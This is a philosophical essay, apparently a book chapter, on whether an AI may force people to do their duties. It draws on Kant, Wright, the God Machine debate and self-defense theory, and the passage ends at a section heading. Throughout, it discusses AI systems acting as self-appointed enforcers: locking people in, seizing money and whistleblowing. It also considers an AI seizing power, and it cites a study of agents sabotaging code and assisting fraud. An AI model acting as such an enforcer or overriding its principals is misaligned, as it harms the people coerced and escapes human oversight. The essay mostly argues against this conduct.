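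### A being with rights and no duties

An AI without public authority might still claim the kind of natural authority over people that many believers think God has. Kant considers this possibility in the introduction to *The Metaphysics of Morals*, where he lists four kinds of being with which people might conceivably have a relation of right.

| What the being has | Kant's example | Is there a relation of right? |
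|---|---|---|
| Neither rights nor duties | Irrational beings | No |
| Both rights and duties | Human beings | Yes |
| Duties but no rights | Slaves or bondsmen | No |
| Rights but no duties | God | No |

Kant says that we and irrational beings cannot put each other under an obligation. Beings with duties but no rights would be human beings without legal personality. He thinks that philosophy cannot establish a relation of right with God, because God is not an object of possible experience, but he does not deny that God has rights over people.

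An AI that coerced people and answered to nobody would be in God's position only if nobody were *entitled* to hold it to its duties. If it answers to nobody only because nobody is strong enough to stop it, it is like a tyrant with a large army, who has the same duties as anyone else and is neglecting them. Even a very moral AI might accept that it has many ethical duties but deny that anyone may enforce them.

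Kant's principle of innate equality would defeat this claim, because it makes obligations of right mutual. If the AI is a rational being with rights, people also have rights against it. If it is not, it has no rights, including any right to coerce, and the people who run it are the ones coercing. Kant's reason for finding no relation of right between people and God, that people can have no experience of God, would not defeat the claim, because they can have experience of an AI.

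Moral insight does not seem to give anyone a right to coerce. A chess grandmaster who always sees the best move may not move the pieces in other people's games. This counts against a defender of the AI who replies that the principle holds only among beings of roughly equal moral insight.

In his theory of the state, Kant wrote that a ruler has only rights against his subjects and no duties that they may compel him to perform, which sounds much like God's position. So Kant cannot object to the AI just because nobody may coerce it. He has to object that the AI acts for itself, whereas the ruler acts for the united will of the people. A legislature could then remove the objection by appointing the AI to enforce its laws, whether the AI's moral insight was superior or ordinary.

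### Wright's rightful machines

Wright applies this part of Kant's philosophy to the design of autonomous machines. *Rightful Machines* begins with the Moral Machine Experiment, in which millions of people said whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should hit. Most would kill one person to save five. Most also preferred, in general, to spare the young over the old, women over men, the fit over the overweight and people of high status over people of low status. Wright thinks a car built to act on those preferences would be an immoral machine. In Wright's view, designers should first make their machines comply with duties of right, as legitimate public law defines them. When people's rights are in dispute, the law takes priority over anyone's private ethical opinion, including the machine's.

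Wright tests this on two cases. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Even if a machine on the bridge calculates that pushing him would save the most lives, it must leave him alone, because public law already gives him a right that others not force him to die to save the five. In the other case, the machine is driving the trolley and could turn it onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead of five. The machine has a legal duty not to kill the one and another not to kill the five. Wright thinks that nobody can rightfully enforce either duty until a public authority settles the conflict, and different places may settle it differently. Until then, the machine may fall back on ethics and kill as few people as possible.

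Conflicts like this raise the question of what logic the machine should use. In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, "you must do *a*" and "you must not do *a*" can never both be true. But a council might require drivers to stop at stop signs, forbid them to stop in front of military bases, and then put up a stop sign in front of a base. A machine that used the standard logic could not describe this conflict. Some other logics can describe it but leave it unresolved. Wright favours systems that can describe the conflict and must then resolve it, either by choosing between consistent sets of obligations or by explicitly revising the rules. Resolving it matters for an enforcer because a machine that fined drivers both for stopping and for not stopping would be coercing them arbitrarily.

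Wright also thinks designers can specify duties of right more precisely. It is easier to say what Minnesota's law on helping at the scene of an accident requires than what kindness requires. And since people can fulfil duties of right from any motive, it does not matter whether a machine can be truly virtuous. Perhaps Wright's most important reason is that machines acting on popular ethical preferences could end up managing human affairs in the service of some partial ideal. Wright argues that machines that keep to duties of right will avoid "paternalistic ethical meddling".

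This protects the woman in *Giving*, because the law does not let private parties take other people's money for good causes. It probably protects the husband in *Affair* as well. Wright counts keeping a promise as a duty of right only if the promise meets the law's criteria for a contract, and few legal systems would let a stranger lock a man in his house to keep him faithful. Wright's view is therefore more favorable to the husband than Kant's own remarks about promises.

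Wright argues that nobody may enforce duties of virtue because people dispute what these duties require in particular cases. This reasoning can protect people even from an AI that is always right, although anyone who disagreed with it would be mistaken. Wright wants public authority, not expertise, to settle disputes about rights. Two people who disagree about a boundary are equals, and being right about where it runs does not make one the other's judge.

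A later paper, Wright's *Humanity Compatible* (2023), considers a patient who refuses a treatment that she knows would be good for her, because she is afraid of the pain. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed building AIs that learn people's preferences about their whole future lives and help satisfy them. Wright worries that such an AI might decide that the patient really wants the treatment, and then force or manipulate her into it. A Kantian AI would respect her refusal first, and then try to help her overcome her fear. Many people would agree with Wright about the patient. But she has no duty to anyone else to accept the treatment, so the case does not settle what an AI may do to a husband who is about to wrong his wife.

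### A machine that enforced every law

*Rightful Machines* is about how machines themselves should act. But a machine could obey the law perfectly and also try to make everyone else obey it, so we need to know whether Wright's view rules this out.

If nobody has appointed the machine, the law would usually forbid it to enforce duties. States generally don't let people collect debts or punish crimes on their own, with exceptions such as defending someone from an attack. A machine that took £200 from Tom would break the law it is supposed to respect, even though he owes the money. It could still restrain the man in *Assault*. In *Pond* it could threaten the passer-by only if the law allowed private parties to do so.

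Once a legislature appoints the machine to enforce the law, this protection disappears, except in part for private debts. A court normally waits for the creditor to sue, so Nadia could still forgive her brother. But no private person can forgive a speeding fine, and on Wright's view the machine has no reason to overlook one.

A machine that caught every offender could make the law much harsher without anyone changing it, because legislators may set penalties knowing that the police will miss most offences. Suppose the fine for speeding is £60 and the police catch one speeder in 200. Speeding then costs a driver 30p on average each time. If a machine caught everyone, speeding would cost £60 each time, 200 times as much.

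Kant's principles partly limit this. On Ripstein's reading, a threat may interfere with freedom no more than it must to prevent the wrong, so a legislature that appointed a perfect enforcer would probably have to reduce its fines. But people would still depend on the legislature not to make too many things illegal. Some countries make adultery a crime, and if the husband in *Affair* lived in one of them, a machine ordered to prevent crimes might lock him in.

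Wright could reply that a law is legitimate only if it respects everyone's equal freedom, and that a law against adultery does not, so the machine should leave the door unlocked. But the machine would then have to judge for itself which laws are legitimate, and this would bring back some of the private judgement that Wright wanted to exclude.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, forbids them to adopt goals that their instructions don't entail. Its examples of forbidden goals include earning revenue for OpenAI, avoiding shutdown, and "acting as an enforcer of laws or morality", such as by whistleblowing or vigilantism. Neither users nor the developers who build products on the models can override this rule. If a user has fallen out with a colleague, a model may suggest what to say but may not message the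 colleague on its own initiative. It may also politely object to a request, as long as it respects the user's final decision.

OpenAI has since updated the document, in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes it describes in its *Model Release Notes* do not mention the rule against enforcement.

The rule still allows models some role in enforcement. A model may consider law or morality as far as following its instructions requires, so an authority could perhaps use one to help enforce the law. OpenAI also does some enforcement itself. It uses automated monitoring to detect misuse and, after human review, may notify the police of an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety.

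One of OpenAI's reasons for limiting its models in this way would apply even if they never made moral mistakes. *Our approach to the Model Spec* considers training models to decide which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, and says that OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This resembles Kant's objection to people who enforce their own judgement, except that OpenAI is questioning its own authority rather than the model's. If OpenAI let a model with flawless moral judgement overrule people, the company would still have made that decision on everyone's behalf.

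OpenAI says its models do not yet fully follow the *Model Spec*. Other researchers have also found models getting involved in reporting wrongdoing. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four kinds of failure in advanced models acting as autonomous agents. It lists coaching whistleblowers alongside sabotaging code and assisting fraud, although a coach presumably leaves the decision to report to someone else.

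Kant's argument counts less against whistleblowing than against vigilantism. A vigilante puts his own judgement in place of the court's, whereas a whistleblower who goes to the authorities tells them what he knows and lets them decide. If an AI saw the man in *Assault* hit his neighbour and called the police, it would use no force itself, so it would seem to need no more standing than any other witness. Someone who thinks AIs should not report people therefore needs a different objection. The obvious ones are that people tell an AI things in confidence, and that a system with hundreds of millions of users could report far more people than any human informer could.

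## What is lost when right conduct is forced

A legislature could give an AI the standing to enforce some duties, but the people it coerced might still lose something. If the AI removes only wrong options, they seem to lose only the chance to act wrongly, and it is hard to see why anyone should want that chance. Much of the debate about whether it matters concerns an imaginary machine that controls people's decisions.

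### The God Machine

Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson introduced the God Machine in a 2012 article, which also appeared in Greek as *Ηθική Ενίσχυση, Ελευθερία και το Μηχάνημα του Θεού* (2018). In the story, set in 2050, scientists have modified people's genes so that each neuron sends a signal when it fires, and a worldwide network carries these signals to a self-teaching computer. The computer monitors everyone's thoughts, beliefs, desires and intentions, and can change them within nanoseconds.

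The machine seldom changes anyone's intentions. It does so when someone intends to murder and will inevitably act on it, but it ignores minor lies and infidelities. People in the story disagree about whether it should also stop adultery and cheating in exams. The machine itself decides to prevent only acts that would have sent someone to prison, and the prisons then close.

The would-be murderer believes that he changed his own mind, and he credits his moral education. People know that the machine exists and suspect that it intervenes, but nobody knows how often. Some value complete freedom so much that they take extra training to get rid of their bad intentions, so the machine has nothing to change.

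Savulescu and Persson accept that the machine takes away some freedom, but think the loss is worth it. The law already forbids serious crimes, so the machine prevents only what nobody was free to do. A man who changes his mind about a murder is better off than one who spends his life in prison, and his intended victim stays alive. People who connect themselves to the machine voluntarily exercise their autonomy, as Ulysses did when he had his men tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens and survive. Adults whom others connect against their will do lose autonomy, but Savulescu and Persson think that human well-being and respect for basic rights outweigh this loss.

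Persson and Savulescu (2016) do not want a machine that enforces every duty. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, they say that interfering with people's freedom is bad in itself, so only preventing something worse, such as murder, torture or rape, can justify it. The God Machine would therefore leave the woman in *Giving* alone, and in most countries the husband in *Affair* too. If it intervened only against wrongs punishable by prison, the passer-by in *Pond* would turn back in Poland, where refusing an easy rescue can lead to prison, but walk on in Vermont, where it leads at most to a fine.

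### Harris on the freedom to fall

The bioethicist John Harris (2010) argues in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* that control of this kind would destroy virtue, because "there is no virtue in doing what you must". He quotes Milton's *Paradise Lost*, where God says that he made man "sufficient to have stood, though free to fall". People who know what is good still have to choose it, and Harris argues that they cannot choose well unless they are also free to choose badly.

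Persson and Savulescu reply with a case based on the work of the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. In it, you weigh the reasons and decide to do the right thing. Unknown to you, a mechanism in your brain would force you to decide this way if you were about to decide otherwise, but it never has to act. You could not have decided wrongly, yet you seem to deserve as much praise as someone without the mechanism, because you acted for the same reasons.

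This is a good reply for people whom the machine leaves alone, but not for those whose intentions it replaces, and nobody can tell which group they are in. *Objections to the God Machine Thought Experiment* points out that people seem unable to give themselves or others warranted praise for refraining from grossly immoral acts. A man who wanted to kill his brother and then relented might deserve great credit or none, and he would never find out which. An AI that used locks and threats would at least let people know when it had stopped them.

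Harris (2016), in *Moral Blindness*, answers that people can lose a freedom without ever trying to use it. He thinks you lose something if someone secretly cancels your passport, even if you never travel. He thinks the same of a seriously ill woman who has hoarded painkillers in case she wants to end her life, if the God Machine replaces them with sugar pills and she dies naturally without ever trying to take them. He also thinks he would lose something if the machine wiped out his ability to speak Italian while he slept.

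He is probably right, but travelling and speaking Italian are not wrong, and Harris thinks the ill woman's decision is hers to make. If a passport failed only when its holder was on the way to commit a murder, it would be much harder to say what the holder had lost. So Harris's examples show that an option can matter even if nobody uses it, but not that a *wrong* option matters.

In their last reply, *Enharrisment*, Persson and Savulescu repeat that the God Machine undermines freedom and that freedom has to be balanced against other values, such as well-being. David DeGrazia, quoted in *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement*, also warns against exaggerating the value of freedom, since moral behaviour is extremely important however free it is. Such balancing may show that force is justified, but whether the person forced has a complaint depends on what they lose and whether anyone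 owed it to them. The table lists four things that force might take away.

| Possible loss | *Assault* | *Pond* | *Giving* | *Affair* | Does it give the person forced a complaint? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral worth of the act | Only if he would have stopped himself | Partly; he may still come to act for the child's sake | Only if she would have changed her mind | Only if he would have turned back | No |
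| Development of character | Hardly | Could go either way | A little, since she does nothing herself | A little | Only if force is constant |
| Meaning of the act | No | Hardly | Sometimes | Yes, but mainly for other couples | No |
| Independence from another's will | Not through the grip alone | For as long as the rescue takes | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless something defeats it |

### Moral worth

An act has moral worth, in Kant's sense, if the person does it because it is right. In each of the four cases the person was about to do wrong, so the AI took away at most the chance of a worthy act. The husband in *Affair* might have started to leave, thought of his wife and gone back in. The passer-by in *Pond* can still earn some credit if he forgets the threat halfway and keeps going for the child's sake.

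Losing such a chance doesn't seem enough to justify a complaint. If two strangers run to save the child and one reaches her first, the faster runner deprives the slower one of a worthy act but does not wrong him. If the husband has a complaint that the slower runner lacks, the reason must be that the AI locked him in, not that he missed a chance to be good.

Someone who is made to do good may also get some satisfaction from it. In 2007 William Harbaugh, Ulrich Mayr and Daniel Burghart reported an experiment in which they gave 19 women $100 each and scanned their brains while money moved from their accounts to a local food bank. Some transfers were compulsory, like a tax, and the women could accept or refuse the others. Brain areas that respond to rewards became more active when the food bank gained money, even when the transfer was compulsory, and more active still when the women chose to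 give. Women whose brains responded more strongly to the food bank's gains also tended to give more when they had the choice.

So a woman who has to pay for a good cause may still feel some of the pleasure of giving, although 19 people is a small sample. But pleasure isn't the same as moral worth, since someone who hates parting with her money and gives because she ought to may deserve more credit than someone who enjoys it. Pleasure also doesn't show that the transfer was permissible. If a thief sent your money to a food bank, you might be glad it went there and not to a casino, but the thief would still have wronged you. Unlike the woman in *Giving*, the women in the scanner had agreed to take part and were giving away money that the experimenters had just handed them.

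### Character

Harris worries that the God Machine would stop people from learning from their moral mistakes. Persson and Savulescu reply that people could still learn from lesser wrongs, such as petty theft and tax evasion, and that some lessons are not worth the harm they require. They cite Ivan in Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, who tells of a couple who systematically abused their little daughter and asks why anyone should come to know good and evil if it takes such suffering.

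In *Assault*, too, whatever the man would learn from hitting his neighbour, the neighbour should not have to suffer a broken nose to teach him. If an AI stopped only serious wrongs, people could still learn from lesser ones. But an AI that enforced every duty would stop the lesser wrongs as well, so nobody would ever let a friend down, see how she took it, and have to put it right.

Force can sometimes improve people. Parents make small children share their toys in the hope that sharing will become a habit, and the passer-by might discover in the water that he is braver than he thought, though he might also come out resenting the child. The method of enforcement probably matters too. Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, argues that a teacher must be ready to defend what she teaches with reasons the pupil could accept or dispute, whereas someone who alters another person's brain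 treats that person as an object. An AI that locks the husband's door and tells him why falls somewhere between the two. It has taken away his choice of how to spend the evening, but he can still think, and say, that the AI is wrong.

In *Autonomy and the Ethics of Biological Behaviour Modification*, Savulescu, Douglas and Persson describe a later version of the God Machine, in which a government changes people's intentions through implants that began as mobile phones. They consider the objection that people have a stronger claim against interference with their minds than against confinement, and reply that twenty years in prison also alters the mind. It does, but a prisoner can notice what prison is doing to him and try to resist it, which is impossible for someone who does not know that anyone has replaced his intention.

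Economists have tested whether control makes people less generous. In a game that Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld reported in 2006, one player had 120 points and decided how many to give up. Each point he gave up was worth two points to the other player, who could either trust him or impose a minimum on how many he gave up. The first player said beforehand how many points he would give up in each case.

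| Minimum | Average given when trusted | Average given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Control backfired when the required minimum was low, but helped when it was higher. The first result has not held up very well. In 2012 Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner reported that they had repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, using 476 participants in all. Some people still gave less under control, but the effect was usually too small to make control ineffective.

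Even the original result would not tell us much about *Giving*. The player with the points did not clearly owe the other player anything, so the minimum was not enforcing a duty. It also came from the person who stood to gain from it, and may have looked like an insult. People might react differently to a minimum set by a third party.

Other experiments measure how far compulsory contributions displace voluntary ones. In 1993 James Andreoni had people in groups of three contribute tokens to a common fund. When he required each of them to put in two tokens, their average voluntary contribution fell from 2.78 tokens to 1.35, so each compulsory token displaced about 0.7 of a voluntary one. In a 2005 study by Catherine Eckel, Philip Grossman and Rachel Johnston, people decided how much to give to a charity that already had some money. That money displaced nearly everything they would otherwise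 have given if they learned it was a tax on their own funds, but almost nothing if the wording hid this.

Displacement affects how much good a compulsory scheme does. An AI that took £500 from each of a group of regular donors might raise total donations by much less than £500 per donor. Taking money from the woman in *Giving* would displace nothing, since she was not going to give any.

But displacement is a poor measure of character. Suppose a man means to give £20 to a shelter, but the AI first takes £20 from him and sends it there. If he then gives nothing more, the forced gift has fully displaced his own, yet he may care about the shelter as much as he did before. Even if the experiments had found that force makes people kinder, the woman could still object that the AI had no right to take her money.

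If force did make her more selfish, that would be bad for the people around her and perhaps for her too. But people often make one another's characters worse without violating anyone's claims. A rich aunt who leaves her nephew a fortune may make him lazy, but she has not wronged him. By contrast, a grown woman whose parents never let her decide anything, so that she never developed any judgement of her own, has a serious complaint against them. People might have a similar complaint against an AI that enforced every duty from their childhood onwards, but hardly against one that locked a door once.

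### Meaning

People value thanks and fidelity partly for what they express, and force may spoil that. In *Affair*, however, the husband has already decided to go out that evening, so there is no fidelity for the lock to spoil. The lock prevents him from betraying his wife, although it leaves her with a husband who is at home against his will.

Couples who would have been faithful anyway lose more. Suppose the AI will lock any door in the street to prevent an affair. The man next door stays in because he loves his wife, and his fidelity is as real as the good decision in Frankfurt's case. But his wife can no longer learn much from his staying in, because she can't be sure that he could have gone. Similarly, an uncle who knows that the AI makes every neglectful nephew visit will find his own nephew's visit harder to enjoy, because he can't be sure that his nephew could have stayed away.

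This hardly matters in *Assault* and *Pond*. The neighbour wants not to be hit and the child wants to be out of the water, and neither is looking for an expression of regard. *Giving* is less clear. A hospice can use £500 whoever sends it, but if it once nursed the woman's mother, a gift from her would also have been a way of thanking the nurses, which a transfer by the AI is not.

The couple next door may well have a complaint about this, but the husband in *Affair* is in a weak position to make it on his own behalf, because he was about to make his promise meaningless himself.

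### Independence from another's will

Sparrow argues that the God Machine completely removes people's freedom, including that of people whose minds it never changes. He relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are free only if nobody dominates them. A slave with a kind master may do as he likes all day, but he is not free, because the master could stop him at any time. Similarly, the God Machine could control any of our motives, not only murderous ones.

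If he is at least partly right, people can lose something important even when the machine removes only worthless options. A man who never wanted to murder anyone does not miss the chance, but he now lives under a power that could change his mind about anything. The passport that fails only for murderers raises the same worry, because whoever controls it must know why everyone is travelling and be able to stop any of them.

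This also helps with a problem that Pugh (2017), in *Moral Bio-enhancement, Freedom, Value and the Parity Principle*, finds in Harris's objection. Harris has to explain why moral conformity does not outweigh the freedom to fall, which is difficult if that freedom is only the chance to do something terrible. Pugh considers an alternative objection that treats freedom as a relation between people. On a view like that, what matters is who has power over whom, so someone could have a complaint without showing that the wrong act was worth anything.

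Sparrow goes too far when he says that the machine removes freedom *altogether*. The police in any country could overpower almost any of its citizens, but we do not usually conclude that the citizens are slaves. Pettit's own view is that power does not dominate people if they control it. Along these lines, Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review the God Machine and decide which borderline acts it should prevent.

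Persson and Savulescu add, however, that some acts, such as killing or torturing innocent people, should be permanently on the machine's black list, and that others should be permanently permitted. If members of the assembly were about to change one of these rules, the machine would interfere with their decision. They defend this by pointing out that democracies make terrible mistakes, such as the rise of Hitler. Many constitutions also protect some rights against majorities, but a constitution leaves legislators able to think and argue against it, and the people who enforce it are themselves subject to law. If the machine may change the members' minds about how to control it, the assembly does not control it.

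The man in *Assault* has no complaint based on independence about the AI's grip on his arm, because any neighbour could have held him back, and he could have done the same to any of them. If the AI could immobilise everyone in the city and nobody could control it, he would have a complaint about that power, but so would the neighbour it had just protected. The passer-by in *Pond* can complain that he has to serve someone else's purpose for ten minutes. If the child has a claim to an easy rescue, that claim answers his complaint, at least about the rescue itself.

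The woman in *Giving* has a better case. The AI has taken control of what happens to her money, and that would be true even if she had been going to waste all of it. In *Affair*, the husband's promise gives his wife a say in what he does tonight, so he cannot tell her that it is entirely up to him, but he can say so to an AI that answers to nobody, because he promised the AI nothing.

Both complaints would be weaker if citizens really controlled the AI through their legislature. The woman would then be much like a taxpayer. The husband would be at the mercy of his fellow citizens rather than a machine, and he would need a reason why they should not decide how he conducts his marriage. Waldron's idea that people have a right to make the choices that shape their lives might give him one.

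## When a wrong by the enforcer permits resistance

The woman in *Giving* has a complaint when an AI that answers to nobody takes her money, and the husband in *Affair* may have one when it locks his door. But a complaint does not always entitle a person to resist by force. The owner of a house knocked down for a road is owed compensation, but it does not follow that she may use force to stop the demolition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) notes. We therefore need to know when a wrong by the AI permits a person to use force, and how much.

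### The conditions on defensive force

In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a man is trying to kill someone out of jealousy, and the victim can save himself only by throwing a grenade at him. Almost everyone except strict pacifists thinks the victim may throw it. Philosophers usually explain why with four conditions:

- *Wrongful threat*: someone is violating a claim of the defender's, or is about to.
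- *Liability*: the person whom the defender harms has no claim against that harm.
- *Necessity*: the defender has no less harmful way of stopping the threat.
- *Proportionality*: the harm is not excessive compared with what it prevents.

In *Giving*, the AI threatens the woman's claim to decide what happens to her money. If the AI is a machine without rights, she has to justify damaging it only to its owners and anyone who relies on it. If it has rights as a person does, it might plead an honest mistake. The AI is right that she ought to give, and it may have had good reason to think this entitled it to take the money. The main accounts of liability differ in how they treat such a mistake.

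| Account | A threatener is liable only if | An AI that makes an honest mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability (Ferzan) | It deserves blame for the threat | Not liable |
| Responsibility (McMahan, Otsuka) | It is morally responsible for the threat, even if it deserves no blame | Liable |
| Moral status (Quong) | It is responsible and treats the victim as lacking a right that she has | Liable for some mistakes |
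| Causal (Thomson) | It will otherwise violate the victim's right | Liable |

In *Defensive Liability Without Culpability*, Bazargan (2016) calls someone a "minimally responsible threatener" if they bear some responsibility for a wrongful threat but not enough to deserve blame. In McMahan's example, a homeowner has heard that a murderer is on the loose. When the murderer's innocent twin rings her doorbell to ask for a telephone, she reasonably mistakes him for the murderer and aims a shotgun at him. Most people would still let the twin defend himself. According to the legal encyclopedia entry *Justification*, the law similarly lets people defend themselves against an insane assailant, whom it excuses, but not against a police officer who uses necessary force to make a valid arrest.

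On Quong's account, the AI's liability depends on which mistake it made. If it follows Mill and thinks the woman has no claim against being made to do her duty, it is liable because it treats her as lacking a right she has. If it accepts that she has this claim but wrongly thinks other people's need outweighs it, the AI seems not to be liable. David Clark considers this a flaw, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, and he seems right, since she loses her money either way.

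Necessity raises a problem specific to people who are neglecting a duty. The woman can stop the AI from taking her money by giving the money away herself, which harms nobody and is what she ought to do anyway. So it might seem that she never needs to resist.

Suppose Colin owes his neighbour an apology for a rude remark, and a stranger who overheard it raises his fist and says "apologise or I'll hit you". Colin could avoid the punch by apologising, as he ought to, but surely he may step back or block it with his arm instead. If he could stop the stranger only by breaking the stranger's jaw, though, many people would think he should just apologise. So the necessity condition does not require people to give in to anyone who demands that they do their duty. But when giving in is easy and they ought to do the act anyway, that counts against seriously hurting someone to avoid it.

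An opponent could similarly object that any force by the woman would be disproportionate, because she was not entitled to keep the £500 for good and so the AI has taken nothing she could justly have kept. This overlooks the difference between a harm and a wrong. Suppose you have promised your umbrella to your brother, and a stranger grabs it to deliver it for you. You may hold on to the handle, even though you were about to lose the umbrella anyway, but you may not hit him with it. The woman, like you, loses a choice that was hers, which is enough to justify some resistance but not much.

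### From refusing to smashing

People can resist an enforcer in milder or harsher ways, and harsher ones generally need more justification.

| Form of resistance | *Giving* | *Affair* |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | She will not approve the payment | He will not promise to stay in |
| Evasion | She moves the money where the AI cannot reach it | He leaves before the AI locks the door |
| Undoing a restraint | She reverses the transfer | He picks the lock |
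| Damage to the enforcer | She wrecks the computer that runs it | He smashes the machine that controls the lock |

The necessity condition requires people to try milder forms of resistance first. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Should You Stand Your Ground* criticises American laws that let people use force against a threat they could have avoided by crossing the road. Similarly, if the woman can move her money, she has no excuse for wrecking a computer.

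But a mild method might not work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a victim who has a 90% chance of surviving if he kills his attacker and a 10% chance if he only breaks the attacker's arm. Killing seems necessary in that case, but it might not be if breaking the arm gave him a 70% chance. So if moving her money would almost certainly fail, the woman may use a method further down the table, as long as it is proportionate.

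The order can also change when other people would suffer. In an example from *The Limits of Self-Defense* (2016), a victim ought to break an attacker's arm rather than stop him in a way that would cause less harm but to a bystander. Suppose the woman can hide £500 only in her sister's account, and the AI would then freeze her sister's wages. If she could stop the AI by breaking its camera instead, she ought to do that.

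Perhaps nothing in the table would work against a very powerful AI. If force is permitted only when it is necessary to stop a threat, force that cannot stop the threat seems to be forbidden, so a victim with no chance would have to submit. Daniel Statman thinks that a theory with this result must be mistaken. In his example, a gang has surrounded a man who has enough bullets to shoot one or two of them before the rest kill him. Statman argues that the man may shoot because he would be defending his honour, even though he cannot save his life. Edmund Flanigan thinks that such resistance is better understood as a protest against the wrong. Either reason would let the woman refuse to approve a payment that the AI can make without her. But a protest about £500 seems unlikely to justify hurting anyone.

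### Whether Kant's ban on resistance covers an AI

Kant's argument from freedom lets the woman stop a private enforcer, but in *Theory and Practice* (1793) he denied that subjects may ever use force against the state, even when it acts tyrannically.

1. If subjects could resist whenever the head of state violated the constitution, they might disagree with him about whether he had done so.
2. Neither side may judge its own case, so somebody above them both would have to decide.
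3. But nobody can stand above the head of state, since that person would then be the real head of state.
4. If people generally resisted when they thought the state had wronged them, they would destroy the constitution, and with it the only condition in which they can have rights.
5. So subjects may never resist the state by force.

None of this protects an AI that holds no public office. If it and the woman disagree about her money, a court has authority over both of them. Hiding money from the AI endangers the constitution no more than hiding it from a burglar does. Kant says that all members of a commonwealth other than its head may resist one another "in the same way and to the same degree". An AI that appoints itself to enforce morality looks more like the rebels he condemned than a head of state.

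The necessity condition does limit what she may do when there is a court. If she could get her £500 back next week by filling in a form, she may not sabotage the AI tonight.

An AI that overthrew the government would be a harder case for Kant. He says in *The Metaphysics of Morals* that once a revolution has succeeded, its unlawful beginning does not release people from their duty to obey the new government. So an AI that seized power, set up courts and published laws might gain a protection against resistance that it lacked as a private enforcer. Kant also holds that no individual will can make law for a commonwealth, and that a just law is one to which a whole people could agree. But he expects the legislator to follow this standard and does not allow subjects to enforce it. He does say that if a power claims no right and appeals only to force, people may resort to force themselves.

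If a legislature appointed the AI, Kant would leave people free to criticise it publicly but not to resist it. He defends this "freedom of the pen" partly by saying that a ruler who could never be mistaken or ignorant would be more than human. An AI that never erred about what people's duties are would not need correcting on that point, but it might still need criticism for enforcing duties that should not be enforced. Kant also defends this freedom because he thinks each person needs to be convinced by reason that the coercion is lawful, which applies even if the enforcer is always right.

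Few people now accept that the ban on resistance is absolute. The question of who is to decide is a good reason not to take up arms over a tax, but a poor reason to submit to a massacre. Kant himself allows that rebels might not wrong a ruler who had broken a specific agreement with his people, although he thinks they would still act wrongly in the highest degree. He objects to the lawlessness that follows, which is a reason against civil war but not a very strong one against hiding £500.

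### When a greater good justifies the force

Sometimes an enforcer may have a good enough reason to override a person's claim. *Justification and Liability in War* (McMahan 2008) cites Joel Feinberg's example of a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin during a snowstorm and burns some of the furniture to stay alive. The hiker infringes the owner's rights and has to compensate him, but the owner may not defend his cabin against the hiker. If somebody will die tonight unless the AI buys medicine with the woman's £500, the AI is in much the same position as the hiker.

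Philosophers disagree more sharply when the victim would die. McMahan's main example in *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners* (2014) is an air raid on a military target near a border. The explosion will throw debris onto a village in a neutral country and kill the five people who live there. In *The Liability of Justified Attackers* (2016), Steinhoff specifies that the raid has a crew of five and will save 100 innocent civilians who cannot be saved any other way. If this justifies the raid, may the villagers shoot down the plane?

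Steinhoff thinks the villagers may resist, because the crew are about to infringe their rights, while they have infringed nobody's, and people cannot reasonably be expected to give up their lives or limbs for strangers. McMahan replies that liability depends on how to distribute unavoidable harm justly, and that justice gives us no reason to direct the harm at people who are acting out of respect for morality. Helen Frowe goes further in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming* (2018), arguing that people are ordinarily required, not merely permitted, to cause a lesser evil when this is how they can save others. She thinks that if morality requires someone to turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, it cannot also permit that one person to prevent the turn.

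| Philosopher | Is the justified attacker liable? | May the person who is about to die fight back? |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhoff | Yes | Yes |
| McMahan in 2008 | No | Yes, and the attacker may then defend himself too |
| Quong | No | Yes, at least if this does not stop others from being saved |
| McMahan in 2014 | No | He may not kill, but he may block the attack harmlessly |
| Frowe | No | No, not even harmlessly |

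Frowe's last step is doubtful, because one person is sometimes permitted to try to prevent what another has a duty to do. For example, a prosecutor may have a duty to bring a case that the defence lawyer is permitted to try to defeat. But Frowe could reply that courts work better when both lawyers try to win, whereas five people will die if the one man saves himself.

This dispute matters for the AI in Dung's footnote, which might bring about human extinction because extinction would be good. Even if such an AI were justified, Steinhoff's view and McMahan's earlier one suggest that its victims could still fight for their lives. The dispute matters much less in *Giving*, where the woman stands to lose only money. Both philosophers think that if a passer-by breaks into a house to get insulin for a stranger in a diabetic coma, the owner of the insulin may not stop him.

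Steinhoff denies that the passer-by's justification is what protects him. Suppose the passer-by spitefully takes a much more expensive dose when a cheaper one would do. His act is now unjustified, and he is liable to defensive force. But if there is no time to fetch the other dose, the owner must still let him go, or the stranger will die. In another of his examples, a dictator's son is about to slap you out of spite, and his father will kill 100 innocent people if you defend yourself. The son could not complain if you defended yourself, but you ought to take the slap. Similarly, if someone will die without the woman's £500, she may not hide it, even from an AI that has no right to take it.

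The woman may still be able to demand compensation. McMahan suggests that the owner of the insulin has no claim to compensation if he had a duty to give it up. Steinhoff replies that a baker who has accepted an order has a duty to hand over the cheesecake, but the customer still has to pay for it. If the AI paid the woman back, she would have £500 that she still ought to give away, so she would regain only her choice of cause.

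The AI might also have been able to pay for the medicine itself. According to a review on the legal scholarship site Jotwell, Adam Hosein asks whether victims of a lesser evil have a stronger case for fighting back when the agent could have borne the risk instead of imposing it on them. If the AI has £500 of its own, or its owners would gladly pay, it has a poor excuse for taking her money.

### £500 against £1 million

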